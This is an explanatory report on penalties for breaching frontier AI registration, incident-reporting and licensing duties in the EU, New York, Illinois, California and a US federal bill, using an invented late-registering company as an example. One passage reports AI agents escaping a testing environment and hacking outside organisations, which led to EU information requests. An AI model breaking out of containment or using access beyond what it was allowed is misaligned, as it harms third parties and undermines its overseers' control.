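# How breaches of AI registration, reporting and licensing duties are punished: fines, civil penalties and criminal law

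## The duties and the routes by which a breach is pursued

Governments have begun to require the companies that build the most capable AI models to identify themselves to a public authority, report accidents and supply information about their work. In the United States, these duties mostly fall on a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Legislators use this *compute threshold* because they treat the amount of calculation in training as a rough sign of how capable, and how dangerous, a model may be. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and covers more models.

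Much of the design of these laws predates their passage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building. It also discussed a supervisory authority with power to penalise non-compliance, and a licence for releasing, or even developing, a frontier model. Legislators have adopted reporting requirements more readily than licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

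### Four kinds of duty

A *registration duty* obliges a company to file its identity and activity with an authority before or while it carries on that activity. New York's registration duty takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A developer is large if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million. It files the statement, which names the company, its offices, its main owners and three points of contact, with a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Once it has filed the statement and paid its share of the office's costs, the company may go ahead without the office's approval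 of the model.

A *notification duty* obliges a company to tell an authority of an event within a set time. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's threshold or it becomes known that the model will. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which includes section 1428, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting a critical safety incident, such as when a loss of control over a model injures someone.

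A *telemetry duty* obliges a company to supply operating data, such as computing use, chip location or logs, regularly or automatically. AI law has only early forms of this duty. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs procedure under the AI Act, provides for a provider to share information through a software interface in real time or close to it. The European Commission defines the method and duration. New York's large developers must send in a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. These summaries are regular, but a person at the company writes them and decides what they include.

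A *licensing duty* forbids a company to act until an authority gives permission, which the authority can suspend or withdraw. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update) described an American proposal close to a licensing duty, under which a developer could not deploy a covered model, even as an open-source release, unless it complied with a federal evaluation programme. A more recent bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license only the independent organisations that assess the largest developers, while the developers themselves would register. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and the House referred it to committee, but it is not law (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

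### How the breaches differ

Failing to file and filing late are the same breach, lasting for different lengths of time. A false filing is different because the outcome of a dispute may depend on what the person who made the statement knew. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer breaks the rule on public model reports only if it *knowingly* makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression, and the bill exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith. For false information in a registration statement, the bill sets a penalty without mentioning knowledge.

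New York's registration rule works much like a licensing duty, which forbids acting without permission. The statute bars a large developer from developing a model without a filed statement, so each day of unregistered training is itself prohibited, in addition to the failure to file.

Disobeying an order differs from all of these because an official has already examined the company and served the order on it, so the company can hardly plead that it did not know the rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an *emergency order* suspending or restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Wilful breach of such an order is the only crime mentioned in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill.

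### Three routes

An *administrative fine* is a money penalty that a regulator imposes by its own decision, subject to appeal in court. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may impose one on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules. Breaches include withholding information, supplying misleading information and refusing access to a model. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to answer in writing and may ask to see the file. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These powers date from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply, as the Commission explained in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related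 to AI Act obligations for providers*.

A *civil penalty* is a money penalty owed to the state for a breach that is not a crime. In US law, either a court or an agency may impose one, and New York's RAISE Act uses both routes. For a missing or false registration, the office with which companies register levies the penalty itself "after notice and hearing", so the penalty is in effect an administrative fine. For an unreported incident, the attorney general must sue under section 1427 and persuade a court.

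Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but section 1427 provides for a penalty only where a *large* frontier developer fails to do so.

In a *criminal prosecution*, a prosecutor brings the case before a criminal court. *Playing with the Rules* (Moohr, 2011) explains that the prosecutor must usually prove a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, as well as the act, and must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Only this route can lead to prison. It also reaches individuals more readily. The FRONTIER Act's criminal provision covers any person who wilfully violates an emergency order or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation. That wording is wide enough to cover a chief executive who tells engineers to keep a suspended model running.

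The table gives the usual position on each route. Individual statutes depart from it.

| | Administrative fine | Civil penalty in court | Criminal prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regulator, after hearing the company | A court, in a suit by an attorney general | A criminal court, often with a jury in the US |
| Standard of proof | In the US, usually more likely than not; Article 101 of the AI Act has no set formula | Usually more likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
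| State of mind | None for New York registration; intent or negligence in the EU | Often none; knowledge for some false statements | Usually knowledge or wilfulness; none for strict-liability offences |
| Who faces the penalty | Usually the company | Usually the company; individuals where the statute covers any "person" | The company, individuals or both |
| Appeal | To a court, which reviews the regulator's decision | To a higher court | To a higher court; in the US the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal |

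### What the company knew

Under *strict liability*, an official has to prove only the breach, not the person's state of mind. New York's registration penalty works this way, since section 1428 does not mention intent or carelessness. *Negligence* is a failure to perceive a substantial risk that a reasonable person would have perceived. The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*, a guide to federal crimes, distinguishes it from recklessness, where the person sees the risk and disregards it. *Wilful* conduct is deliberate, and for many US regulatory crimes the prosecutor must also show that the defendant knew it was unlawful. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees knew and did in the course of their jobs.

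Strict liability is common in civil enforcement. In criminal law it is old but contested. According to an article from the Federalist Society, some American states began punishing certain regulatory breaches without proof of a guilty mind in the mid-19th century, and the law professor Francis B. Sayre later named these "public welfare offenses". They generally involve things like explosives and toxic substances, whose dangers put people on notice that regulation is likely, according to the Congressional Research Service. Failing to file a form has no obvious danger of this kind, although a company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford a lawyer to look for the rule. Critics of strict-liability crimes argue that they fail to give fair notice, while opponents of reform answer that a blanket requirement of guilty intent could let corporate wrongdoers evade prosecution.

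A deadline can also depend on what the developer knows or believes. New York's 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that knows such facts cannot delay the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred, but the period may never start if the developer never looks for them.

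### Breaches that continue, and breaches by silence

Under a rule of *continuing violation*, each further day that a breach continues, such as a failure to register, counts as a new violation, so the penalty grows until the company complies. The FRONTIER Act expressly applies this rule to reporting breaches, and section 1428 has a similar effect because it sets a daily penalty. Section 1427 has no daily rule, so it is arguable whether failing to report an incident for a month is one violation or thirty.

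Under the EU's Article 101, the Commission considers the duration of the breach when it sets the fine, but there is no daily multiplier. The Commission ordinarily has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, that period begins only on the day the conduct ceases, so a provider that stays silent for six years in breach of a continuing duty can still be fined.

In all these cases the company is punished for failing to act. Legal systems generally punish an omission only where a duty to act already exists, and the registration or reporting statute creates that duty. Harm need not be proved, because a filing is meant to let officials check before harm occurs, and a company that doesn't file denies them that chance even if it causes no damage. If penalties applied only after an accident, a company could stay silent and hope to avoid one, and the regulator might first learn of the model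 from the accident report.

One can accept that reasoning and still think it a minor wrong to file an honest form late. The absence of harm then affects how severe the penalty should be, but a breach has still occurred.

### An invented example: a registration 90 days late

Larkfield is an invented company. It has annual revenue of $600 million, has spent $2 billion on AI development over the past three years, and starts training a model above the compute threshold at a site in New York. It files an accurate registration statement 90 days late, and nobody has been hurt.

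The due date also depends on the law. New York requires the statement to be on file before the training starts. The FRONTIER Act, once fully in effect, would give a newly qualifying developer 90 days to file, so a statement 90 days late under the state law could be on time under the federal one. In the comparison that follows, Larkfield is 90 days past whichever deadline applies.

On the administrative route, the New York office compares the filing date with the date training began, sends Larkfield a notice and holds a hearing. Larkfield can dispute the dates, or dispute that it counts as a large frontier developer. Its lawyers' misreading of the statute is not a defence, but it could still earn some leniency because the office can choose whether to levy a penalty. In the EU, where the equivalent breach would be a late notification, the Commission would have to find at least negligence. That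 would probably not be hard, because a company plans a training run of this size months ahead and knows roughly how much computing it has bought.

On the civil route under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General would sue Larkfield, or a state attorney general could if they had opted in to receive reports under the bill. The government would have to show that, on each of those 90 days, Larkfield was probably developing a frontier model with no current statement on file. It would not have to prove motive. Larkfield could call witnesses before an independent judge and appeal, but both sides would spend longer on the case than on an agency hearing.

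Late registration cannot be prosecuted for now, because neither the RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act makes it a crime. If a legislature created an offence of wilful failure to register, the trial would mostly be about the reason for the delay, which hardly matters under the current rules. The prosecution would fail if Larkfield's engineers had underestimated the size of the run, or if a lawyer had put the date in a calendar and forgotten it, since that is only negligence. But if the chief executive had read a memo about the deadline and decided to keep the run quiet until a funding round closed, a prosecutor would have a case against both the executive and the company, provided that investigators could find the memo.

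### Four views of what should follow

People who agree that Larkfield broke the law can still disagree about the right response. Some think financial penalties are enough, because the breach is a failure to supply information and a large enough penalty will make companies supply it. Others think the duties must be backed by criminal law, because executives can budget for a fine but would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. A third group thinks the power to stop the activity matters most, since a penalty imposed a year later leaves the model running in the meantime. A fourth wants the regulator to help Larkfield file, and to reserve sanctions for companies that refuse or repeat the breach.

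The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it rests on questions of fact. One is whether an authority would have learned of Larkfield's training run if the company had not come forward. Another is whether a heavier penalty would change what companies do, since it is worth having only if it does. But staff who fear prosecution may write less down and report less. The disagreement also concerns fair procedure, including who may impose a penalty and whether the government may use a company's compulsory reports as evidence against it.

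## The case for fines and civil penalties

Legislators have mostly chosen financial penalties for these breaches. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models and the frontier AI acts of California, New York and Illinois all punish a missing registration or report with a fine or a civil penalty. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would do the same and reserve criminal penalties for wilful breaches of an emergency order.

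### Why money

The New York legislature gave its reasons for the RAISE Act in findings that the State Senate printed with the bill that settled the Act's final form. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers gave inconsistent and insufficient information. It concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures by frontier developers are necessary". It also called prompt incident reports essential because they let the government watch for dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

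On this account, the harm is that the government lacks information, and a company that has missed a deadline can still fix that by filing. A daily penalty that stops when the company files gives it a reason to file at once. A criminal trial would probably end long after the information had lost most of its use.

Fines and civil penalties also suit the way these breaches tend to happen. Several people work on a registration or incident report. Engineers estimate the computing power, lawyers read the statute and an executive signs. If the report is not filed, a jury might not find any one person's conduct criminal, even though the company as a whole knew everything it needed to comply. Penalising the company spares officials from working out which employee was at fault, and the penalty falls on the organisation that gained from the delay.

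Officials also have less to prove than in a criminal case, and to a lower standard of proof. Legislators can accept that lower standard partly because a court can order a mistaken fine to be repaid, unlike a prison term, which can't be undone once served.

Fines and civil penalties can rise with the size of the company and the length of the breach. The EU ties its maximum to turnover, New York and Illinois raise theirs for repeated violations, and the FRONTIER Act would set penalties by the day. The AI Act requires fines on model providers to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a percentage of turnover is a simple way to pursue all three aims when providers range from start-ups to Google. Judging whether the sums are large enough to change behaviour requires evidence from other industries.

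Supporters also argue that financial penalties are quick because an agency can impose them without going to court, but this is only partly true of the AI laws. In the American states, agencies can impose only small penalties themselves, and an attorney general has to go to court for large ones. The European Commission can impose very large fines by its own decision, but it has to complete several steps first.

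### From notification to fine in the EU

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission if its model passes the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act presumes that such a model carries *systemic risk*, its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still apply the stricter rules by classifying the model itself once it learns of it. It can also fine the provider for failing to notify.

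Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's powers of investigation escalate in sequence. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model. Christoph regarded this power as the foundation of the others, because without reliable information the AI Office can't judge whether a provider is meeting its duties.

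If the documents do not settle the question, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also lead to an evaluation. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry it out and can demand access to the model, including its source code. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, each demand must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

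Procedural rules for these evaluations, and for the cases that may follow, took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. It may also set minimum performance levels, such as response speed and request capacity. Without them, a provider could technically comply while offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The access must also suit the objectives of the evaluation, which gives the provider some protection against open-ended demands. The law firm CMS, summarising an earlier draft, noted that the Commission might ask for source code, hosting infrastructure and model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). The rules add no new duties for companies,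 a point PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* also made about the draft.

If the Commission finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, it can ask the provider under Article 93 to meet its obligations, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. The provider can offer commitments instead. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed, much as it does in competition cases. Under Article 94, model providers have the procedural rights that EU product law gives other companies, including a reasoned decision and, normally, a chance to respond before the authority decides.

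Article 101 governs the fine. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is therefore the limit for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and the percentage is the limit for larger ones. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph put 3% at more than €9 billion. When setting the amount, the European Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It also takes account of commitments that the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice, so a company that made them early may pay less.

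The same maximum fine applies to a provider that withholds information, misleads the Commission, denies access or fails to carry out a requested measure. The Commission can fine a provider for any of these without showing that the model was dangerous or that the provider broke any other rule.

Christoph gave a lower maximum for withholding information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no such tier. If refusing cost at most 1% and the underlying breach up to 3%, a provider with a serious breach to hide would do better to keep its documents and pay the smaller fine. With a single maximum, the fine for refusing can be as high as the fine for the breach. Refusing may still appeal to a provider that thinks the Commission could never prove the breach without the documents, because it would then be fined only for the refusal.

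The lower figures match the Article 99 tier for giving false information to national authorities. Those authorities, rather than the Commission, fine most other companies under the Act, such as the makers and users of high-risk AI systems. Christoph saw an advantage in keeping model providers out of that arrangement, because enforcement of the EU's data protection law has suffered from being divided among 27 national authorities, some of them under-resourced and inconsistent. Member states have also been slow to carry out their part of the AI Act. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, which were due by 2 August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

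The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the Commission's direct control to some AI *systems*, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. These are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission can carry out inspections for these systems and impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but grants only a power to fine.

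On 12 October 2026, the Commission published draft rules on the procedure for cases about AI systems. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026. The rules would not change fines on model providers under Article 101, so a company that both makes a model and sells a chatbot built on it could face two sets of procedures over related conduct.

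### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but that power does not yet cover every model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models comply if they put them on the market before 2 August 2025. The firm also cited guidance in which the AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool. The office uses formal powers when those talks do not resolve its concerns.

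The office nevertheless sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the office and had found its approach very cooperative until August. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have checked whether the rules covered them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. The office sent additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk.

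In October the public learned that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software on their own) that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty,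 announced the requests at a summit in Dublin and said "we stand ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

An information request is only the first step and does not establish that either company broke the law. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), probably because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. An agent that breaks out of a test is doing harm in the real world, but its developer can argue that the model was still in testing. If that argument succeeds, the Commission could not fine the company for the incident, and the company might say that it did not have to answer questions about it.

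These events support the claim that an administrative body can start quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how soon it can finish. Christoph compared the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. Christoph still thought the cases useful, because platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The team behind those cases had more staff and long experience of competition law. The AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk is small, and Christoph cited a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose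 models by 2030.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, 高 reported. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Even large fines do nothing about incidents that the regulator never hears of. The Commission has opened three channels that may help: a complaint tool for the public, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for people who work with AI providers and want to report a breach.

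### New York, Illinois and California

New York uses two kinds of financial penalty. Section 1428, in the New York State Senate's text, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for registration breaches. The office within the Department of Financial Services that levies this penalty can also recover any unpaid share of the office's running costs. Larkfield, the invented company that registered 90 days late, would owe a penalty of at most $90,000, or 0.015% of its annual revenue. If it had stayed unregistered for a full year, the maximum would be $365,000.

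Section 1427 covers more serious failures and allows larger penalties. The state attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own published safety framework. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt.

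The original act set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which the legislature later cut to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm described the cut, along with a new revenue-based definition of a large developer, as part of a closer alignment with California. Companies that operate in several states gained simpler rules. The cut also shows a weakness in one argument for money penalties, because legislators can lower a penalty as easily as raise it. The amount may depend more on bargaining than on any estimate of what would make a company comply.

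A missing registration might cost a company more than $1,000 a day. Section 1428 applies "in addition to any other penalty", and section 1427 covers a failure to send a "compliant document" that the act requires. The attorney general could argue that a registration statement is such a document and ask for up to $1 million as well. The company would reply that the legislature had set a specific penalty for this breach, and that a statement it "files" is different from a report it "transmits". No court has decided the point, since the act is not yet in force.

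Illinois followed New York closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* described the same two kinds of penalty as in New York. Registration breaches carry a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees, after a hearing before the state's emergency management agency. In cases brought by the attorney general, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor who reads internal records may notice an unreported incident that officials would have missed, so the audit could do more for enforcement than a larger penalty.

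California's law, SB 53, is older and simpler. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, with no higher maximum for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's comparison of the state laws. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. SB 53 has no registration duty, so a developer in Larkfield's position would have had no registration to file late. SB 53 and the Illinois act protect employees who report safety concerns, but the RAISE Act does not.

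In all three states, the large penalties depend on one official's decision to sue. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. A watchdog group that thinks a developer has broken its own safety framework can publish its evidence and send it to the attorney general, but it cannot sue. This protects companies from large numbers of lawsuits over technical defects, but it also leaves enforcement to an elected official with many other priorities, whose office may have no one who can judge whether a model's safeguards matched the published framework.

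### The federal bill

Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a wider proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, earlier in 2026. It had penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, but no registration duty. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compared the draft with the state laws, the Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the acts of California, New York and Illinois most.

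The FRONTIER Act kept the daily penalty and added registration. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer that operates a frontier model without a current registration would owe $10,000 a day. Larkfield would owe $900,000 for its 90 days, which is ten times the New York figure and 0.15% of its annual revenue. The amount is fixed, so a judge who found a violation apparently could not reduce it for a company that had made an honest mistake. Any leniency would have to come from the government, which could decide not to sue.

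The maximum penalty for failing to report, such as missing the 72-hour deadline for a critical safety incident, would be $1 million per violation per day. If Larkfield reported an incident 90 days late, the government could seek up to $90 million. The bill applies the same maximum to separate duties for *very large* developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety practices, give it access to records and staff, and respond to its findings. They could face the penalty for refusing access or making a material misrepresentation in their response.

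The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the earlier draft might be less strict than the state laws, because New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeated violation and do not clearly limit the total for a continuing breach. The same comparison applies to the FRONTIER Act, and the result depends on how a court counts violations under the state laws. If a court treats a 90-day silence as one repeated violation, the maximum is $3 million under state law and $90 million under the federal act. If it treats each day as a new violation, the state maximum could be well above the federal one. A company can predict its exposure more easily under the federal wording, which specifies how violations are counted.

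The bill's $1 million penalty applies to any developer that "violates this section", and the registration duty is in the same section. A government lawyer could therefore ask for up to $1 million a day from an unregistered company. The better reading is probably that the specific penalty of $10,000 prevails, since Congress would otherwise have had little reason to write it. A legislature that wants companies to rely on the smaller figure should say which penalty applies.

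Both penalties would require a lawsuit, which is slower than an agency decision, even for a simple late filing. But the bill would allow more enforcers, since opted-in state attorneys general could sue as well as the federal government. A state official would normally have to notify the federal government first. If the federal government then sued over the same violations, the state case would pause, so the company should not have to fight both at once.

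The next table compares the regimes. The American registration rules and the EU rules for model providers differ most in how large a penalty an agency can impose without going to court.

| Regime and duty | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: duties of model providers, including notification | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
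| EU: information, measures and access | Refusing or misleading the Commission, ignoring a requested measure or denying access, intentionally or negligently | The same | European Commission |
| New York: registration (from January 2027) | No current statement, or false information in one | $1,000 a day | Office within the Department of Financial Services, after a hearing |
| New York: reports and publications (from January 2027) | A missing document, unreported incident, false safety statement or breach of the company's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Court, in a suit by the attorney general |
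| Illinois: registration (from January 2027) | No current statement, or false information in one | $1,000 a day | State emergency management agency, after a hearing |
| Illinois: reports and publications (from January 2027) | Much the same as in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Court, in a suit by the attorney general |
| California: reports and publications | Much the same as in New York | $1 million per violation | Court, in a suit by the attorney general |
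| FRONTIER Act (bill): registration | No current statement, false information in one or an unpaid fee | $10,000 a day | Court, in a suit by the US Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): reports and publications | A missing or late report, or a knowingly false public model report | $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): independent assessment of very large developers | No assessor, denied access or a material misrepresentation | $1 million per violation per day | The same |

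### When a false filing costs no more than a missing one

Critics of these penalties can object that the registration rules punish a false filing no more heavily than a missing one. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for either, and the FRONTIER Act would charge $10,000. Most people would regard the false filing as worse. It misleads the regulator, and an official who has a statement on file has less reason to investigate. New York's office will publish a list of registered developers. A company missing from the list may attract attention, but one that names a false owner will appear on it like any other.

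The daily rate corrects for some of this. A company's expected penalty is roughly the chance of discovery multiplied by the number of days that count and the daily rate. Suppose that Larkfield files nothing and has a 90% chance of discovery after 90 days. At New York's rate, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 90 × $1,000, or $81,000. If it instead files a statement with a false list of owners, and the chance of discovery is only 20%, after two years, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 730 × $1,000. That is $146,000, which is higher because the violation lasts longer.

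These probabilities are invented, and the result also depends on when the penalty starts to run. New York charges it for each day that a company "fails to correct false information". If the count starts on the day of the false filing, the calculation holds. If it starts only when the office points out the error, Larkfield could correct the list within ten days and owe $10,000, for an expected penalty of $2,000. A company that wanted to hide its owners would then choose to file a false list. The department has the power to make rules under the act and could settle the start date before the first case arises.

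Defenders of the flat rate can say that it keeps the procedure simple. An official who wants to impose a larger fine for a deliberate lie has to prove that it was deliberate, and then the hearing is about emails and motives rather than dates. Many false statements in a registration will be ordinary mistakes, such as an old address or a shareholder who has since sold their shares. Charging the same fine for every false statement lets the office deal with them quickly.

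That defence works for an out-of-date address, but it is much weaker for a company that conceals a foreign owner, and the two need not carry the same penalty. The EU has one maximum fine for withholding information and for giving misleading information, but the Commission sets the actual fine by the gravity of the breach and can impose a far larger one for deliberate deception. The FRONTIER Act already treats knowing falsehoods separately elsewhere. A knowingly inaccurate statement in a public model report could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, a hundred times the penalty for false information in a registration. Congress could make the same distinction for registration, with $10,000 a day for any false entry and a much higher maximum where the company knew the entry was false.

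So the objection applies to the flat rates in these particular laws, and a legislature could answer it with a higher civil maximum. The company would still owe the penalty, though, and the executive who invented the list of owners would pay nothing unless the company chose to recover the money.

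## The case for criminal penalties

A *criminal chapter*, the part of a statute that makes certain breaches crimes, lets a prosecutor charge both the company and an executive who lies to the regulator. Two bills in Congress would create new crimes for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime only to defy an emergency order. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would make it a crime to develop certain systems. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

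### Why money may not be enough

A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, hides its training run for 90 days because secrecy will bring in an extra $50 million from investors. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for those 90 days would be $900,000, so the company would come out $49.1 million ahead even if officials were certain to catch it. If they had only a 10% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million, most of Larkfield's $600 million annual revenue, to make hiding the run unprofitable.

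A company cannot pay more than it has, however high legislators set the fine. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Larkfield's revenue for a year would not cover that damage. A developer that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind its rivals also has little to fear from a fine that would bankrupt it.

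Shareholders bear a corporate fine, but they are often not the people who decided to break the rule. The chief executive may have sold shares or left by the time the company is fined. A legislature could fine executives personally, but an employer or insurer may reimburse them where the law allows it, whereas nobody can serve a prison sentence for them. A civil ban on running an AI company would also fall on the individual and would be easier to impose than a prison term, although a founder who is already wealthy might not mind it much.

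Criminal liability could also help employees refuse unlawful instructions. An engineer whose manager says to leave a suspended model running has a stronger reason to refuse if obeying could mean prison, and can give that reason without accusing the manager of bad faith.

The argument is strongest for harm that no payment can repair. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office dated 3 September 2026, warned that people could use AI to develop biological weapons and kill tens of millions. It also said that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had promised to halt or pause work if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accused all three of racing ahead without taking meaningful steps to keep those promises. The press release promotes a bill, so it is not a neutral account of the companies' conduct. But a company that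 breaks a voluntary promise of this kind faces no criminal penalty, and the bill's sponsors want to introduce one.

Criminal penalties deter executives only if they expect prosecutors to win, and convictions are difficult to secure when dozens of people contributed to the decision. Executives may worry less about a ten-year maximum sentence that no court ever imposes than about a fine that follows every breach.

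### The FRONTIER Act and defiance of an order

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or wilfully causes a violation, would face up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. Registration and reporting breaches would remain civil matters.

For a large company, the criminal fine would matter less than the civil penalty for the same conduct. Anyone bound by an emergency order who violates it would owe a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, so Larkfield could owe up to $300 million for ignoring an order for 30 days. The daily rule applies only to the civil penalty, so a court might treat the same 30 days as one crime with a maximum fine of $1 million. The criminal clause therefore adds little to what the company could owe, and would mainly affect the people who could go to prison.

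The wilfulness requirement protects people who make mistakes. If an engineer misses an email and Larkfield's servers keep running a suspended model over a weekend, the company could owe the civil penalty, but nobody would have committed the crime. If the chief executive reads the order and tells staff to rename the model and keep running it, both the executive and the company could face charges.

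Other cases would be harder to judge. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers the developer's modified versions of the suspended model and any later models the developer trains "in substantial part" on its outputs. A developer might release a new model, honestly believing that those outputs made up only a small part of its training. The government could still seek the civil penalty, but in a criminal case a jury would have to decide whether the developer had broken the order on purpose.

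The order would also bind outsiders who know of it and act together with the developer. A cloud company and its managers might be covered if the company read the order and kept renting out machines for the suspended model.

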